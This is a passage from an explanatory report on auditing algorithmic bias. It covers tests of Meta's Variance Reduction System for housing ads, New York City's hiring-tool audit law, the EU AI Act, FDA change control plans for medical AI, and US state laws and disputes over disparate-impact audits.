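The fourth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June, also found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had labelled as job or credit ads as well. Meta had applied the VRS to these ads, and it still met the targets when Guidehouse added them back. By the fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in October, Guidehouse was also examining when privacy noise might make results look better than they were. The repeated reviews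 therefore improved the measurement of Meta's compliance with the agreed targets, but they did not examine whether the targets helped anyone find a home.

### The same ads with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS using only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. The system switches on when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, so they ran each ad once with the label and once without. Because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected the hair ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad mainly to white men.

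The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure sex. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their location, so the researchers arranged their lists to let them infer race from location.

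The VRS reduced variance by race. All 18 ads were above the 10% limit without it, but with it all were below the limit and 15 were below 5%. Variance by sex had much less room to fall, because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the VRS. If many real housing ads are like this, Meta could count them towards its target for sex even though the VRS had hardly changed their variance.

The comparison is slightly biased in favour of the VRS, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the system. Those ads were therefore bound to be close to the estimate on average. But this can't explain the whole result, because the hair ad's audience went from 60–65% Black without the system to 43–44% with it.

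With the system on, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. The two figures largely reflect the same change, because both ads in a pair had the same budget. If $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, each person costs about 11% more. For the hair ad, the number of people reached fell in both groups in four of six pairs, so the audience became more balanced without either group gaining.

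The two ads in a pair went to different random lists of voters so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but this means competition from other advertisers could have differed between them. The researchers repeated each test on three sets of lists, which makes the overall pattern less likely to be due to chance. These were small, one-day campaigns in one state, however, and the cost may differ for a large housing ad that runs for months.

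### Meeting the target without reaching more people

Part of the problem is that the settlement counts impressions, and one person can account for many of them. If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions would be equally divided and the variance would be zero, even though 100 times as many men as women had seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad. Counting impressions has some value, since someone may notice an ad only the third time it appears, but reach is closer to what fair housing law is meant to protect.

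The settlement also counts small and large ads equally. The target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit, and these could be the largest ads. The researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Housing ads may follow a different size pattern, and the researchers have no evidence that Meta exempted large ones. A reviewer could settle the question by using Guidehouse's data to report results separately for small and large ads.

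Meta could meet the target by showing an ad less often to the group that had been seeing it more. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, which draws on the same research, calls for a rule against such "leveling down". She also points out that the VRS measures only race and sex, and measures them separately. The complaint had also alleged discrimination based on religion, disability, family status and national origin. An ad could be balanced by race and by sex and still rarely reach Black women, just as gaps in individual jobs didn't show in pymetrics's overall totals.

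The settlement's defenders have a good case that it improved on what came before. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice stressed that Meta had never been under court oversight for how it targets and delivers ads. The department expected the system to reduce variance substantially, and the independent test showed that it did for race. Meta argued that it could not wait for experts to agree on what fairness in advertising means. It also admitted that the system has little time to correct an ad with few impressions, that its measurements arrive late, and that reducing one gap can conflict with reducing another.

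The ordinary auction favors people who are likely to click and cheap to reach, so a fairness rule that changes the audience may well raise the price of ads. The dispute is over how much the price rises and who pays. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget between groups, and found that it reached more people in every group than Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) did, at a lower cost. To use it widely, Meta would probably need to sort users by estimated race, which it designed the VRS to avoid. The result still suggests that some of the extra cost came from Meta's design and not from balancing the audience itself.

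### Job ads and other countries

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023. Meta did not have to meet the housing targets for these ads, and the system seems to have had much less effect on them. Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad under each label, on three audiences each time:

| Label on the hair ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
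|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible share was 42%, so the job and credit versions were still more than 10 points away. This result comes from only one ad, which was not for a job, but it is a good reason not to assume a correction works equally well everywhere a company says it has applied it.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex, and France's Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion that October. Both cases relied on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. In those tests, job ads for mechanics, for example, went mostly to men although the group had not targeted either sex. The findings show that Meta had not solved the delivery problem everywhere it operated, more than two years after it introduced the VRS to correct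 it in American housing ads. Meta's 2023 announcements covered only the United States and Canada, so the European findings are not evidence that the VRS failed. Unlike a court, neither equality body can compel Meta to change its system.

Education ads were also outside the original system. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a lawsuit over racial differences in who sees these ads, brought under Washington, D.C.'s civil rights and consumer protection laws. The court called such treatment "archetypal" discrimination.

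### After June 27, 2026

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. After that date, Meta no longer had to meet the targets, report its results or pay for a reviewer, unless the court extended the settlement. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the VRS still runs. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court record, updated in November 2025, shows no filing after January 2023. The latest review listed on the Justice Department's case page covers the period to August 2024, though the department last updated the page in January 2025.

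In July 2026, Meta still required advertisers to label housing, job and credit ads, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. The label used to switch on the VRS, but the rule also supports Meta's limits on targeting, so it could remain in place without the VRS.

Civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman, who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica when the settlement was announced that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility. With the targets gone, Meta has a financial reason to weaken a correction that makes ads more expensive. Researchers could still check whether it has done so by running the hair ad again with and without the housing label, at $20 for each version, and repeating the pair on several audiences. If both versions went mostly to Black users, the correction would probably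 be off or much weaker than before.

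## Laws that say when a system must be tested again

Meta's duty to report on its housing ads came from a settlement and applied only to Meta. A law can require every company that uses a certain kind of system to test it, but lawmakers then have to decide what triggers a new test. The table compares four sets of rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Trigger | Rules | Who tests | Standard | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
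|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year has passed | New York City's hiring law | An independent auditor | No pass mark | The public sees a summary | Nothing under this law |
| The system or its purpose changes | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Usually the provider | The Act's general requirements | Authorities, on request | The provider must fix or withdraw the system and may face a fine |
| The maker carries out a planned update | US medical device rules | The maker | Limits the regulator approved beforehand | The maker, and the regulator if it inspects | The maker does not release the update |
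| Someone brings a discrimination claim | California's employment rules | The employer, if it chooses to | Anti-discrimination law | The agency or court handling the claim | The employer has a weaker defence |

### A yearly audit in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The employer is responsible for the audit even if it rents the tool, though a vendor may arrange one for its customers. The city does not vet auditors, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop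 the tool.

If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, up to 23 ratios in all. The auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

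The scoring rate can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores. If 52 people from group A and 48 from group B score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. If 14 of the top 20 are from group A and 6 are from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The law requires the employer to publish only the first figure. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the required measures for not reflecting how employers use the tools.

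Auditors normally use records of real applicants. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Those employers may have used the tool for different types of job, so an audit can hide gaps in individual jobs, as pymetrics's totals did. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Upstart's monitor and Meta estimated people's race, but the city does not allow auditors to estimate race or sex. This avoids estimation errors, but the ratios leave out people who did not report this information.

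The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city has also not explained in its guidance whether a vendor's update turns a tool into a new one that needs its own audit. A year is a long time between audits for software built on a language model, because the provider may replace the model in that time, as Facchini found.

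### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

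The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers might use the same software in slightly different ways, and only one of them would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City.

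Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have published mainly the favourable results. In a companion study, several auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because a low ratio could help someone sue, while the penalty under the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

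Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Each audit contains many ratios, which helps explain the difference from the earlier result. If each of 23 ratios independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and some may be due to chance in small groups.

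Audits were not consistently repeated each year. For 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 follow-ups from 2024. Some of those seemed to use data from the same period as the first report, so the employer had met the deadline without new evidence. Employers or auditors sometimes posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Without a version number for the tool, readers also couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a change in the tool.

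Some audits based on test data revealed nothing about the tool. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. On average, random scores don't differ between groups, however the real tool scores applicants.

Missing data affected many more audits, since 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

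lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 55% of white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.91. Another 30 applicants do not state their race. If all 30 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 50 ÷ 130, or 38%, and the ratio would be 0.70. If it selected all 30, the ratio would be 1.12. By the same method, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones.

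The city did little to find such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know the employer uses it.

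The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Stricter enforcement could get more employers to publish audits, but it would not add a pass mark or separate the results by job.

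### A new assessment when the system changes in Europe

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before putting them on the market and again after a substantial change. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment. The duties for these uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For medical devices and other products already covered by EU safety law, the duties now start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

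The rules generally apply to a system on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A provider could therefore keep an old, biased hiring tool outside the rules by leaving its design unchanged.

The Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and providers of hiring, education and credit systems carry out the assessment themselves. The 2026 amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help with the missing data that weakened the New York audits.

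After release, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs, and the deployer must monitor it too. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, such as to fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Evidence of harm can therefore trigger action even if the system has not changed. A provider that finds its system does not comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

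A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For example, if the provider of a hiring tool described monthly retraining and its limits in the first assessment, the monthly updates need no new assessment. Replacing the tool's language model could need one if the first assessment did not cover it.

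However, the provider can find out whether an unplanned change affects compliance only by testing the new version. A provider that assumes the change is harmless might never run the test that would show it isn't. The definition works much better for a change of purpose, which the provider can recognise without testing.

A deployer can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants could therefore take on all the duties of a company that builds hiring software, including checking training data it has never seen. The original provider normally has to supply the necessary information, but not if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer would lack the documents it needs to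 meet its duties.

Providers also lack a finished technical standard for bias. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18283, on how to assess and treat bias in AI systems. Once the EU recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, gave November 2026 as the planned date for the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a positive public consultation can now replace the final vote for some delayed AI standards, with any comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18283 takes this route, providers could get it well before December 2027, but possibly with flaws that reviewers had already pointed out.

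The draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. Companies do have to define fairness for each use, but an employer that never specified equal selection rates might argue that unequal rates are not unwanted bias. Whether that argument would succeed depends largely on how far the final text limits companies' choice of definition.

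### Medical updates approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is poorly suited to AI models that makers want to retrain often. In 2022 Congress therefore let the agency approve a device together with its planned updates, which the maker describes in a predetermined change control plan.

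The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each change the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and release the change, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without asking again. The maker should not release an update that fails the agreed tests, and a change outside the plan can require a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance covers labelling and quality control.

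The agency expects the maker to use data that represent the patients the device is meant for, and to consider the risk of unintended bias when assessing a change. The maker proposes performance limits and the agency reviews them, but the agency does not set one maximum gap between groups for all devices.

If those limits apply only to overall performance, a new version can pass even though it works poorly for one group. Suppose a plan lets a maker retrain an X-ray model if the new version finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs, and half of the patients with the condition are women. A version that finds 97% of cases in men and 85% in women would pass, because it finds 91% overall. If the plan also required at least 88% in each sex, that version would fail and hospitals would keep the old one.

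A similar plan might have helped Upstart, which gave up the protection the CFPB had granted it so that it could change its lending model quickly. If Upstart and the CFPB had agreed in advance on permitted changes and on limits for each group, Upstart could have made some updates immediately. The plan might still not have covered a large batch of new variables.

Change control plans require tests when the maker updates the model, but an unchanged model can also become less accurate, as Davis and colleagues' surgical models did. New York's yearly deadline would cover this gap. Device makers must also monitor and report problems, but a gradual loss of accuracy in one patient group is much harder to notice than a broken device.

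### State laws and federal opposition

California does not require employers to run bias tests on a schedule. Since October 1, 2025, its civil rights rules have made clear that an employer can be liable for discrimination through an automated system. If someone brings a claim, the agency or court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. An employer that last tested its tool two years ago and has updated it three times since would therefore have weak evidence in its defence. This gives employers a reason to re-audit after a change, but the evidence is only examined if an applicant suspects discrimination and brings a claim. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

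Illinois also relies on general anti-discrimination rules. Since January 1, 2026, employers there have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and state law forbids them to use it in a discriminatory way, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone much further by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assess them at least once a year, and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Deployers would also have had to report discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. The yearly deadline, the modification rule and the reporting duty could each have caught problems the others missed.

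The Colorado AI Act never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that requires transparency, record-keeping and human review. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

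Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the state acted in response to complaints from industry and the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He singled out Colorado's act, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

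An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. Colorado's retreat suggests that a state may back down before a court decides.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Gerchick and colleagues consider New York's audits inadequate as tests of bias and want to improve them. They recommend that employers send every audit to a public agency, keep old audits online, identify the version of the tool tested and test for bias against more groups. These changes would let people follow a tool over time. They would not help if an employer can still decide that the law does not cover its tool, so the law's definition of a covered tool would have to change as well. For example, the law could require employers to file a short statement for every screening tool they use, even when they believe the tool needs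 no audit.

A pass mark is another possible remedy, but it gives companies a number to aim at. Pymetrics said it used 0.8 as a pass mark before release, and some of its models still had large gaps among real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor chooses the data or model that gives the most flattering result. A pass mark would make this more tempting, especially while auditors can pool data across jobs or use test data they design themselves. It would work best alongside rules on which data auditors can use.

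Businesses object to the cost and to the number of different rules. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes "an increasingly complex compliance landscape" for employers in that state alone. A thorough review can be expensive, as Upstart's was, though a basic calculation of impact ratios should cost far less. Small employers have a harder problem, because many will never have enough applicants for one job to detect even a large gap between groups.

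New York's pooled audits make compliance cheaper for such employers, but they may learn almost nothing from the results about how the tool works for their own applicants. Placing the main duty on vendors would be a better compromise. A vendor knows when it changes the model, sees results from many customers and could spread the cost among them. It could test each version once and report outcomes separately for each employer and job with enough applicants. New York's law puts the duty on employers alone, partly because the city has limited power over software companies based elsewhere. A state or national law could reach more of those companies.

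Opponents of disparate impact standards argue that a difference in selection rates is not evidence that anyone acted unfairly, because groups can differ in education, experience or interest in a job. They fear that employers who have to watch these rates will adjust decisions by race to keep the rates similar. The Justice Department's legal office has also raised constitutional objections.

The best support for this view is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful racial discrimination, because the city did not have strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. An employer that sees a low impact ratio and changes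 its tool's decisions after people have applied could face the same charge.

But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The search for an alternative to Upstart's model was closer to this, because the monitor compared models in advance and Upstart would have applied whichever one it chose to all later applicants. Opponents can reply that choosing a model for its racial results still lets race influence who gets a loan or a job. Defenders see no unfairness if both models predict equally well, since no applicant had a right to the one with the larger racial gap, but this defence is weaker when the alternative is less accurate.

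The objection is weaker against New York's law, which requires employers to publish impact ratios but not to change any decision. Even if federal agencies stop bringing disparate impact cases, employers still face legal risk, because Congress wrote the standard into employment law in 1991 and rejected applicants can sue. A published audit could be part of their evidence.
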